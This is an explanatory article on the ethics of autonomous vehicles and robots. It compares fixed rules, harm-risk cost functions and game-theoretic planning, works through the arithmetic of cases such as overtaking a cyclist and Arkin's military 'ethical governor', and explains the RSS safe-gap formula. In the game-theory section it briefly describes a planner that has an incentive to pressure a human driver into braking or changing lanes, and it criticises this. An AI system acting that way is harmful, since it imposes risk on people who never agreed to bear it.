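# Fixed moral rules, risk estimates and game theory in the ethics of autonomous vehicles and robots

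## One road decision made by a rule, by a risk estimate and by a game

The ethics of autonomous vehicles and robots is the study of how machines that move among people should act when their actions can hurt someone. An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven by software, so nobody inside has to steer or brake. Designers once hoped to write fixed moral rules into these machines. Many now have the machine estimate how much harm each available action is likely to cause, choose the action with the lowest estimate, and update the estimates as new information arrives. Others draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

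An ordinary overtaking manoeuvre shows how these approaches differ. An AV is following a cyclist along a narrow two-lane road as an oncoming car approaches. The AV can stay behind the bicycle, squeeze past inside its own lane, or cross the centre line to give the cyclist room. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out that this is an ethical choice, because moving closer to a cyclist raises both the probability of a collision and the expected damage, so the distance an AV keeps determines who bears how much risk. This is true even though no crash is imminent and a human driver would decide in a second or two without thinking of it as ethics.

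### A rule about the gap

Many places have a law or official guidance on how much space a motorist should leave when passing a cyclist. Germany's road traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires at least 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres outside it. California's *Vehicle Code section 21760* sets the minimum at three feet, about 0.9 metres. Britain's Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph and more at higher speeds, according to Cambridgeshire County Council's *Close pass campaign*.

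As a rough example, suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide, a car is 1.9 metres wide, and a cyclist's outer elbow is 0.9 metres from the edge of the lane. If the car stays in the lane as it passes, the gap is at most 0.7 metres, which is too little under all three standards. Leaving 1.5 metres puts the car 0.8 metres over the centre line, and leaving 2 metres puts it 1.3 metres over. German law also permits overtaking only when the driver can see that it will not hinder oncoming traffic at any point, so the AV waits if a car is approaching.

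Engineers can write such a rule into software as a hard constraint, a condition that an action must meet whatever would be gained by breaking it. The software first discards every path that leaves too small a gap, then compares the remaining paths for speed or comfort. This is close to deontology, the family of moral theories that judges an act by whether it respects a duty or a rule. Human drivers do not always treat traffic law as a hard constraint. California fines a driver $35 for breaking the three-foot rule, or $220 if a collision injures the cyclist, and a driver in a hurry may decide that saving time is worth $35.

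The Californian statute, however, allows an exception when traffic or road conditions make three feet impossible. The driver must then slow to a prudent speed and may pass only when doing so would not endanger the cyclist, taking into account the vehicle's size and speed, the weather, visibility and the road surface. Software that had to obey this part of the law would need some way to estimate danger.

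### An estimate of the harm

The part of an AV's software that compares possible paths and picks one, many times while driving, is the planner. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner from the Technical University of Munich that calculates a risk to each road user for each candidate path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, and harm is the severity of injury if the collision happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the squeeze past the cyclist carries a 0.02 chance of a collision with harm 0.5. The risk to the cyclist is

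0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010.

These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic and are far too high for a real road. The Munich team tied its harm scale to the probability of a serious injury, so a harm of 0.5 means a crash has a roughly even chance of causing one. A risk of 0.010 would then mean one seriously injured cyclist for every hundred passes. Hardly any of the danger falls on the people in the car. In the Munich model, expected injury grows with the sudden change in a person's speed, and the lighter party's speed changes more. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes about seventeen times as much as the car's.

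The planner chooses between paths using a cost function, a formula that gives each possible action a number, and takes the action with the lowest. Geisslinger and colleagues normally add up terms for risk, comfort and mobility. Waiting behind the bicycle therefore adds to the total, because it delays the passengers. Moving out across the line lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the oncoming driver's, and a full score has to weigh the two against each other. The approach resembles consequentialism, which judges an act by its outcomes or, where they are uncertain, by its expected outcomes.

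If the planner relied on this kind of formula alone, a heavy enough weight on delay could justify almost any small risk to the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues guard against this by setting a maximum acceptable risk. In their example of cyclists on a road, overtaking exceeds this threshold and staying behind does not, so the AV stays behind. The German rule gave the same answer, but here the answer depends on where someone set the threshold. The threshold is also weaker than a hard constraint, because the planner may choose a path that exceeds it, though only when every path does. The planner then drops comfort and mobility from the formula and looks for the path with the lowest risk cost.

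A simulation from Delft shows how much can depend on the weights. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) placed an AV behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a no-passing line and no oncoming traffic. They adapted the case from an incident in which a Tesla running driver-assistance software stayed behind a cyclist while a human driver overtook illegally. They compared four paths: passing with a small, medium or large gap, and not passing. They scored each path from the standpoint of a policymaker who cares about lane rules, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car behind for long.

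With equal weights on the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker, the tightest pass scored highest and waiting scored lowest. This ranking depends as much on the formulas as on the road. The driver's and cyclist's scores both fall the longer the car follows closely, so two of the three scores count against waiting, and Suryana and colleagues chose how fast they fall. Small changes in the weights abruptly switched which path scored highest, and a dominant weight on the policymaker made waiting the best choice. Suryana and colleagues also concede that their formula treats compliance as a matter of degree, while a police officer may regard crossing the line as either legal or illegal.

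Deciding whose risk to calculate is also difficult. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that two road users in the same encounter can face different risks, because one may suffer more in a crash and each sees different things. An AV has its own planned path in memory, whereas a cyclist has to guess what the vehicle behind will do. In one of their simulations, an AV planning a left turn at a junction turned ahead of another vehicle when it minimised only the risk calculated from its own perspective, but stopped and let that vehicle pass when the calculation also included the risk from the other road users' perspective.

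### A prediction about the oncoming driver

This section has so far treated the driver of the approaching car as little more than a moving obstacle, and the other vehicles in the junction simulation kept to their paths whatever the AV did. But a real driver who sees an AV move towards the centre line will probably respond. She may brake, steer closer to her own verge, or hold her speed and expect the AV to drop back. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) calls driving "fundamentally a game-theoretic problem" and sets out to model how a human driver and an AV influence each other.

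A planner built this way can find options that a plain forecast would rule out. If she is likely to slow down once the AV signals and edges out, a wide pass may become possible. The method raises its own ethical problem because the AV can now act to change her behaviour. In the 2018 work's simulated example, an AV comes up behind a slower human-driven car and has an incentive to press the driver into changing lanes. The AV goes round only if the driver stays in the lane.

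Researchers disagree about how to model the human. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will react. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) treats overtaking as a Stackelberg game because the planner controls only the AV. It adds measurements of real drivers because people deviate from the predicted response. The 2018 work argues against treating a human as a pure follower. To respond as assumed, the human would have to see or predict the AV's exact planned path, which is hardly realistic more than a very short time ahead.

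German law leaves little room for such a manoeuvre in the cyclist scene. If the AV can pass only because the oncoming driver brakes, it hinders her. The code also allows a road user to rely on someone else giving way only after the two have reached an understanding, which is difficult to do by eye contact when the driver's seat is empty. Predicting that she will brake does not establish that the AV is entitled to make her brake. Contractualism judges an act by whether it follows principles that no affected person could reasonably reject, and a driver who must brake to save the AV's passengers half a minute has an obvious reason to object.

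### Three meanings of "statistical"

People use "statistical" in three different senses when they describe AV decisions. Often the word refers to probabilities estimated from data. The Munich planner uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict where other road users will go, and its harm formula comes from American crash records. The 0.02 in the cyclist scene stands for such an estimate.

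A statistical life is one expected death spread over many people, none of whom anyone can name in advance. If a close pass kills a cyclist once in ten million times and a fleet of AVs makes ten million such passes a year, its operator should expect one death a year, even though the cyclist will almost certainly survive any given pass. Fixed rules involve this kind of calculation too. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that authorities already weigh acceptable risk against traffic flow when they set speed limits and safety distances, even if nobody writes down how much risk they accept for a given gain in traffic flow.

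In machine learning, "policy" commonly means a learned mapping from what a machine senses to what it does. Engineers can train a policy with a reward, a number that the learning system tries to maximise. For the cyclist scene, they might add points for progress along the road and subtract many more whenever the car came within 1.5 metres of the bicycle. After enough practice, the car would hang back or pass wide, even though its software contained no rule stating a minimum gap. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports that some researchers use game theory to design the reward. Control engineers also use "policy" for a mapping that they calculate from a model. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) computed one that set a test vehicle's acceleration according to how likely a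 pedestrian was to cross.

A vehicle can be statistical in one of these ways but not another. For example, the Munich planner estimates probabilities from data, but people choose the weights in its cost function by hand.

### Two feedback loops

An AV's planner updates its estimates throughout a drive. The Munich software follows its chosen path for a single time step, then generates and scores a new set of paths. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes a simulation in which an AV behind a truck first dropped back to get a better view of the opposite lane, which also left it space to return to. It planned 15 half-second steps ahead and replanned at every step, so when an oncoming vehicle appeared early enough, it slowed, abandoned the overtaking attempt and merged back behind the truck. New facts enter the planner's formulas during such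 an episode, but the formulas and their weights stay the same.

Between drives, engineers can change the formulas and the learned policy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the robotaxi company organises this work around a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the Driver and identifies its weaknesses. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a secondary summary of the company's account, adds that the Critic flags poor behaviour in recordings of real drives and that improved versions of those episodes become training material.

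Replaying the recordings is not enough, according to Waymo (2026), because the surrounding traffic in a replay does not react to the AV. In a replay of the cyclist scene, the oncoming driver would do whatever she did that day, even if the new software pulled out in front of her. Waymo therefore also uses simulations in which other vehicles react.

A person can intervene in this slower loop. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) reports that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates, and that a governance structure guides the decision. By the company's own account, people make this decision and can take their time over it, which they cannot do in the half-second when a planner accepts or rejects a gap.

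### What the scene leaves open

Rules and risk estimates can be parts of one system. California's statute contains both, as does the design in *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (2021), in which rules select the manoeuvre, such as following, overtaking or aborting, and a planner computes the path. But combining them does not remove every conflict. In the Delft simulation, equal weights favoured an illegal pass, so somebody still has to decide whether the vehicle should obey the line or follow the score.

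A legislature sets a passing distance in public, but the weight on a passenger's delay may be set in a company's software, where the cyclist has no say in it. Tolksdorf and colleagues write that the AV's designer is currently the one mainly responsible for balancing safety, travel efficiency and ethics. bidt adds that such a choice has a much wider effect than one motorist's habits, because every vehicle with similar programming repeats it. If a car injures the cyclist during a pass that its planner had scored as acceptable, investigators could question the engineer who set the weight, the company that released the software or the authority that allowed it on the road.

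## 1942 to 2014: moral rules for robots

In his short story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws. A robot must not hurt a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that duty. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with human safety or with an order. Much early work on robot ethics shared the idea behind these laws that a machine acts well if its rules are good and it obeys them.

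Asimov's own plot shows how this can fail. Two men on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its self-protection because the robot was expensive. Speedy walks towards the pool until the danger near it makes self-protection outweigh the order, then backs away. It ends up circling at the distance where the two balance, until one of the men deliberately puts himself in danger and the duty to save a human overrides both.

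Speedy circles because the story gives each law a strength that varies with the situation. If the laws had formed a strict ranking, the order would have overridden self-protection at every distance and Speedy would have walked straight in. In that respect, the laws are more like weighted terms in a cost function than hard constraints.

### Top-down and bottom-up design

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), helped give researchers terms for the ways of putting morality into a robot. Alaieri and Vellino summarise these terms in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*. In a top-down design, programmers turn an explicit moral theory into an algorithm, and the robot only has to work out when each part applies. In a bottom-up design, they train or evolve the robot until its behaviour resembles good human conduct. In a hybrid design, the robot starts from principles that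 people have fixed in advance but keeps learning from experience.

For the AV behind the cyclist, a written rule setting the minimum gap is top-down, and a policy trained with rewards is bottom-up. A hybrid might learn how to overtake but take its minimum gap from the written rule.

Top-down designs need a way to settle conflicts between rules. Alaieri and Vellino give the example of the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include keeping promises and not deceiving anyone. A robot that has promised to keep a secret may have to either break its promise or deceive someone.

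### A governor for a military robot

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told New Scientist that ethical military robots might be a comparatively easy place to start, because treaties already contain the laws of war. With money from the US Army Research Office, his team designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

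Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works. When the robot's control software proposes to fire, the governor turns data from sensors and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then checks these against two lists. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force in a particular mission. The obligations come from the rules of engagement alone. The shot can go ahead only if

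no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies.

If either test fails, the governor blocks the shot and shows a human commander the reason. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside its kill zone. Its control software proposed an attack, as the team had set it to do for every identified enemy. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which triggered a prohibition.

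A shot that passes both tests must also be proportionate. The governor searches for a combination of weapon and release position that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians, and it blocks the attack if the harm is still too great for the target's military importance. In another of the team's simulations, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack. This rule-based design therefore still depended on an estimate of harm, and somebody had to set how much civilian harm destroying a convoy could justify, though the prototype used hypothetical values.

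Arkin and colleagues added a way for the robot to respond to its mistakes. They call it guilt, though they stress that it is only a number and that the robot feels nothing. In their example, the robot drops a bomb after predicting no civilian harm, but two civilians die and a building suffers bad damage. The number rises by

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The two deaths contribute only 1 point each. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for casualties and damage beyond what the target's importance allowed, and the 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. As the total climbs, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first, and at 100 it loses all of them until people have reviewed the mission. If the target had been important enough to allow the deaths and damage, the same bomb would have added only 1.5. Arkin and colleagues say they chose these weights arbitrarily, as placeholders.

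The governor also depends on its true-or-false statements being correct. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can accurately tell soldiers from civilians, but concede that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense meant to use the design.

### Duties inferred from ethicists' judgements

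Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, worked on what a care robot should do when a patient refuses medicine, using a small robot that reminds people to take their medication. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, the robot has to weigh the benefit of the medicine, the harm of missing it and the patient's right to decide. Philosophers call the corresponding duties prima facie duties, because each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it.

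A list of duties does not determine which duty matters more. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons describe a solution inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which is to generalise from judgements about particular cases, test the result on further cases, and repeat.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, apply this to a car that can take control from its driver. They score each action on five duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means that it violates it. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane and nothing ahead explains it. The ethically preferable action is to take control, so the program subtracts the scores for leaving the driver alone from the scores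 for taking control:

(1, 1, −1, 0, 0) − (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, −2, 0, 0).

In this case, a gain of 2 in lane-keeping outweighs a loss of 2 in autonomy. The program starts with a principle that accepts every action, then tightens it until, in every case, the principle accepts the preferred action and rejects the alternative. It produced a principle with five clauses from six cases. Under one clause, the car should stop a driver from speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life, for example by rushing a passenger to hospital.

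To test GenEth, the Andersons put 28 questions from four fields, including search and rescue, to five ethicists. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. But one of the five, who agreed every time, had worked on the project. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The evidence is also weaker because 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from.

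Six cases are also too few to show what form the principle should take. The Andersons reject a simple weighted sum of duties because they had proved earlier that it could not capture how duties interact. Yet a weighted sum fits all six driving cases if the five duties have weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2.

The learned principle can also contradict itself. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and hold the lane. One clause ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone because it keeps the lane better, while another ranks leaving the driver alone higher because it does more to prevent imminent harm. The Andersons acknowledge that their principle does not cover everything a driving system would have to do, and expect more cases to refine it.

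### Winfield's robot and the hole

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to try such principles in a physical robot, the Andersons' and an experiment by Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts from a scene in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. Software simulates each of the robot's four possible actions and rates the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

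| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it should move ahead and to the right, and bump into the person before she reaches the hole. Winfield and colleagues point out that this rule closely matches Asimov's law about human safety. The example also shows that this single law can conflict with itself, because the robot must risk hurting the person to keep her from coming to harm.

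They tested the idea with small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole was a virtual square with 60-centimetre sides, and only the rescuing robot, A, could detect it. Every half second, a laptop linked to A simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead. Alone, A steered round the hole to its goal in every run. The team then added a robot called H, which stood in for a person and drove straight at the hole. Each time, A left its route and cut across H's path, H's collision avoidance turned H away, and A went on to its goal.

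The team then added another stand-in, H2, so that two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield reports 33 runs in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). A saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14 (about 42%). Videos of the failures showed A setting off towards one robot, turning almost at once towards the other, and losing so much time that both reached the hole.

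A dithered partly because its software started afresh every half second and kept no memory of its previous choice. This had helped in the earlier runs by letting A correct its prediction when H did not travel in a perfectly straight line, but it also meant that A could abandon a rescue it had begun. When A did save a robot, it was often because small accidental differences in position or timing had led it to detect that robot's danger first.

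Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Winfield adds that they wanted to see what happened in a balanced dilemma. But A did not need a good moral reason to prefer one robot. Winfield says there was clearly time to save one, so even an arbitrary rule, such as finishing the rescue already under way, would probably have prevented most of the 14 double failures. Winfield's talk *Could we make a moral machine?* (2016) included a clip of a later robot that was still indecisive but could save both.

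### When the danger is only probable

These designs handle uncertain dangers poorly. Suppose Arkin's robot calculates a 10% chance that its target is near a hospital. The prohibition only works with statements that are true or false. If any chance counts as true, the robot can almost never fire, and an AV with a similar rule against hitting people could never drive. If only certainty counts, the robot may fire despite the 10% chance.

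Arkin's team used a threshold for a related problem, identifying the target. The robot may fire only if its estimated probability that the target is an enemy is high enough. With a 95% threshold, up to one in twenty permitted targets could be someone else, assuming the robot's estimates are accurate. People have to choose this threshold, as they do the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk.

Winfield's danger scale mixes probability with severity. A likely fall into the hole scores 10, the same as a fatal outcome. A's software also simulates only one future for each action. The Andersons leave probability out of the principle and assign it to other parts of the system. Those parts must then classify, for example, a 10% chance of hitting someone as a full violation of the duty to prevent harm, a slight one or none at all, which is a moral judgment.

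Winfield came to see his robot as consequentialist. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, published on Robohub, he writes that a robot can estimate consequences, and that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties.

### Inspecting and proving the rules

Defenders of explicit rules reply that people can check the rules before anyone gets hurt. Alaieri and Vellino argue that people will trust a robot only if they can predict its decisions and get an explanation afterwards. A rule-based robot can report the rule it applied. By contrast, even the developers of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, found it hard to explain some of its moves. The Andersons' system learns, but it keeps part of this advantage because a user can trace each clause of its principle back to the cases that produced it.

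Explicit rules also make it easier to say who is responsible. Alaieri and Vellino argue that designers who wrote the rules are responsible for them, as are owners who knew what the rules were. Arkin's design bans a robot from firing once it has too much "guilt". Operators may be able to override the ban, but only if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

Rules also suit formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. In one method, model checking, a computer explores every state that a model of the program can reach. The prohibition that saved the funeral depends on whether the robot has identified its target and whether the target is near a cultural landmark. These two facts give four combinations, which anyone can check by hand. Ten such facts give 1,024, which is still easy for a computer. In 2015 Louise Dennis, Michael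 Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to the decision-making in a version of Winfield's system. Because rules can be checked, engineers later wrote traffic rules into vehicle controllers, and others gave learning robots written constitutions.

A proof of this kind covers the decision but not the information behind it. If a camera mistakes a hospital for a warehouse, a verified governor can still permit the attack. The proof may also check too weak a property. Even if a model checker proved that Winfield's robot picks the action least dangerous to others at every half-second step, the robot could still turn back and forth until both of the other robots were in the hole. To rule out dithering, the proof would have to cover the whole run, including how the other robots move, and it would hold only if they moved as the model assumed.

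## 2015 onward: rules as hard limits in vehicle control and in law

A car's control software has to produce numbers for steering, braking and acceleration many times a second, so anyone who wants it to follow a moral rule must turn the rule into mathematics. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) found this easier than philosophers might expect. They start from optimal control, in which software looks for the commands that minimize a cost function. They associate cost functions with consequentialism and constraints with duties.

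### Duties as constraints, other aims as costs

Their basic example is a car that should follow a path without jerking the wheel:

cost = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the path) + C₂ × (sum of steering changes).

Suppose one option drifts 0.2 metres off the path at five points and needs 2 degrees of steering, while another stays exactly on the path but needs 6 degrees. With C₁ = 10 and C₂ = 1, the gentle option totals 2 + 2 = 4 and the exact one totals 6. The car picks the lower total, so it drifts a little. If C₁ rises to 40, the gentle option totals 10 and the car follows the path exactly.

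An engineer could add pedestrians to the same sum and make the penalty for hitting one a million times the penalty for turning the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this because such unequal penalties can produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. A sum also suggests that a collision can be traded against smooth steering. They would instead make avoiding collisions a constraint, so that the software chooses only among paths that miss everyone, however abrupt the steering.

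When no such path exists, engineers use a "soft constraint", a rule that the vehicle follows whenever possible and that adds a very high penalty when broken. Gerdes and Thornton rank these penalties in the style of Asimov's laws. The AV should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless that is the only way to follow the first two rules.

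The rules cover collisions rather than injuries because an AV's sensors can roughly identify an object but can't determine how badly a crash would hurt someone. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a poor result, since a minor injury to a pedestrian may cost society less than heavy damage to property. They think people might accept such results in return for a car that clearly gives priority to human life.

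However, a ranking enforced by weights can still be reversed. Suppose the software penalises a path for each metre it cuts into the space around others, with a penalty of 1,000 per metre for a pedestrian and 100 per metre for a vehicle. Cutting 0.1 metres into the pedestrian's space adds a penalty of 100, while cutting 1.5 metres into the vehicle's space adds 150, so the software would choose the path that cuts into the pedestrian's space. Larger weights make such reversals rarer, but they bring back the numerical problems that constraints were meant to solve.

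Gerdes and Thornton propose a strict rule against collisions but treat traffic laws as soft constraints, with penalties for breaking them. Human drivers speed a little, roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van. In the simulations, a car on a two-lane road meets an obstacle in its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. If the boundaries are soft and the penalty for crossing the centre line in a passing zone is low, the car goes round on the left when nothing is coming. Where passing is too dangerous, it can use the shoulder.

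Thornton, Pan and colleagues brought the subject into an engineering journal with *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017). Later writers cite it as a source on planners that combine hard constraints, such as avoiding a collision, with penalties for an uncomfortable ride.

### Goodall's one per cent

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher who prefers to treat crash ethics as risk management, objects that a car built to keep such rules may take terrible risks. For example, a car about to hit another vehicle might be certain to have a slow, mild crash if it brakes, but have a 1% chance of getting clear if it accelerates. Only accelerating could keep the rule against collisions, so the car may accelerate.

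With invented numbers, suppose the mild crash has a harm of 0.02 and the fast one a harm of 0.5. The risks are

braking: 1 × 0.02 = 0.02
accelerating: 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495.

Accelerating is about 25 times as risky. The objection does not apply to every constrained planner. Software that works from its single best forecast would predict a collision either way, so the soft constraint would become a penalty to minimize. If that penalty rose with impact speed, the car would brake. But Gerdes and Thornton's three rules rank collisions only by what the car hits, not by impact speed. They also do not specify how probable an escape must be before it counts as a way to obey.

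Thornton herself later worked with probabilities. She derived her policy for approaching a pedestrian from a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when an important fact, such as the pedestrian's intention, is hidden.

### From collision rules to a duty of care

Gerdes later worked with engineers at Ford on a different basis for the rules. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the project began with Ford's policy of always following the law. The group asked whether that policy applied to automated driving and when, if ever, an AV could ethically break a traffic law.

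In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) base AV ethics on the duty of care, the legal duty to act with reasonable care towards people one's actions could hurt. They regard American traffic law, court decisions and jury instructions as a social contract that already contains the ethics of driving. An AV owes care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision only if it has no lawful way to avoid it, expects greater harm from obeying, and breaches no duty to anyone else. Otherwise it must obey every explicit rule. Where the law uses words such as "practicable", the AV may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is not unreasonable.

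These principles can reverse the result of the 2016 ranking. Suppose a pedestrian steps out so close to an AV that it can miss her only by swerving into an oncoming car. Under the 2016 rules the AV swerves, because a collision with a vehicle is acceptable if it spares a pedestrian. The 2022 principles forbid the swerve because of the duty of care to the people in the oncoming car, who had no part in the conflict, so the AV brakes in its lane and may hit the pedestrian.

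Later work also treats traffic law as a stricter limit. In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton had treated it as a factor that the car could weigh against mobility. D'Amato and colleagues object to this kind of weighing because a driver has no clear legal defence for breaking an unambiguous rule when nobody is in imminent danger. They add that if AVs obey the law, legislators can reliably change the fleet's speed by changing the speed limit. An AV may still pass a double-parked van, but only where the law's exception for obstructions can reasonably cover it.

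The legal defence of necessity also requires estimates. Florida's jury instructions, for example, require that the danger was real and imminent, that the defendant had no reasonable alternative, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues note that swerving into a lane the car cannot see may be negligent, because nobody could reasonably determine the harm in advance.

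The duty of care only partly resolves Goodall's problem. A jury could easily find it unreasonable to accelerate for a 1% chance of escape. But D'Amato and colleagues define harm, in their principle about breaking traffic rules, as a collision of any severity. This again leaves out the difference between Goodall's mild crash and his serious one, so the reasonableness standard has to account for it. Each state's courts also interpret the duty separately, and few traffic cases reach an appeal court, so an engineer often has no ruling to follow.

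Gerdes argues in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that this social contract already defines how safe an AV must be, although developers still have to translate "reasonable" into engineering terms.

### A safe following distance

America's model traffic code forbids a driver to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", but a self-driving car's planning software needs a distance in metres. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives one. The paper comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. Under these rules, a driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or seize the right of way, should take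 care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they imagine a bad but plausible case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The AV needs a moment to respond, and during that moment it may even be speeding up. Then it brakes until it stops. Let

v = the AV's speed
u = the front car's speed
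t = the AV's response time
a = the AV's greatest acceleration during that time
b = the least braking that the AV then applies
B = the hardest braking expected from the front car.

While it responds, the AV covers at most vt + ½at² and reaches a speed of v + at. A car that brakes steadily from speed s at a rate b travels s²/(2b) before it stops, so the AV needs another (v + at)²/(2b). The front car travels u²/(2B). The gap has to cover the difference:

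safe gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the AV brakes at 4 m/s², then

safe gap = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls from 57.8 to 38.5 metres and the safe gap falls to 23.9 metres. The table adds two cases in which the front car brakes harder.

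| AV's braking (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 48.2 |
| 4 | no limit | 68.2 |

All four gaps are "safe" by the same formula at the same speed, but they were calculated with different assumptions about how hard cars brake. Suppose an AV keeps the 43.2-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², when the software was set to assume a maximum of 8. If everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, the AV hits the stopped car at about 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h). Whoever chose 8 accepted this risk to allow a shorter gap.

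Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a limit on the front car's braking involves a trade-off. Without that limit, the AV would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set the values.

The proof that an AV following the rule never hits the car in front works by induction. The situation becomes dangerous when the gap first falls below the safe distance. Once its response time has passed, the AV must brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Because the gap was safe just before, this response is enough to prevent a collision. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of RSS, supports the result. It used a theorem prover to establish that the rules for driving behind another car prevent collisions, then turned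 the verified model into Python code for simulation.

RSS aims only to ensure that the AV never causes an accident. Such a proof does not rule out other cars hitting the AV, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent a neighbour from swerving into it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the model in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The restatement lets engineers work out what the rules imply without using the equations of motion.

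RSS also has a formula for cars driving towards each other. It adds the two stopping distances, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side to brake harder. If the AV has crossed the centre line to pass the cyclist and a car is coming towards it, both at 20 metres per second, the safe distance is about 117 metres. This assumes braking of 6 m/s² for the AV, 4 m/s² for the other car and the earlier values for the rest.

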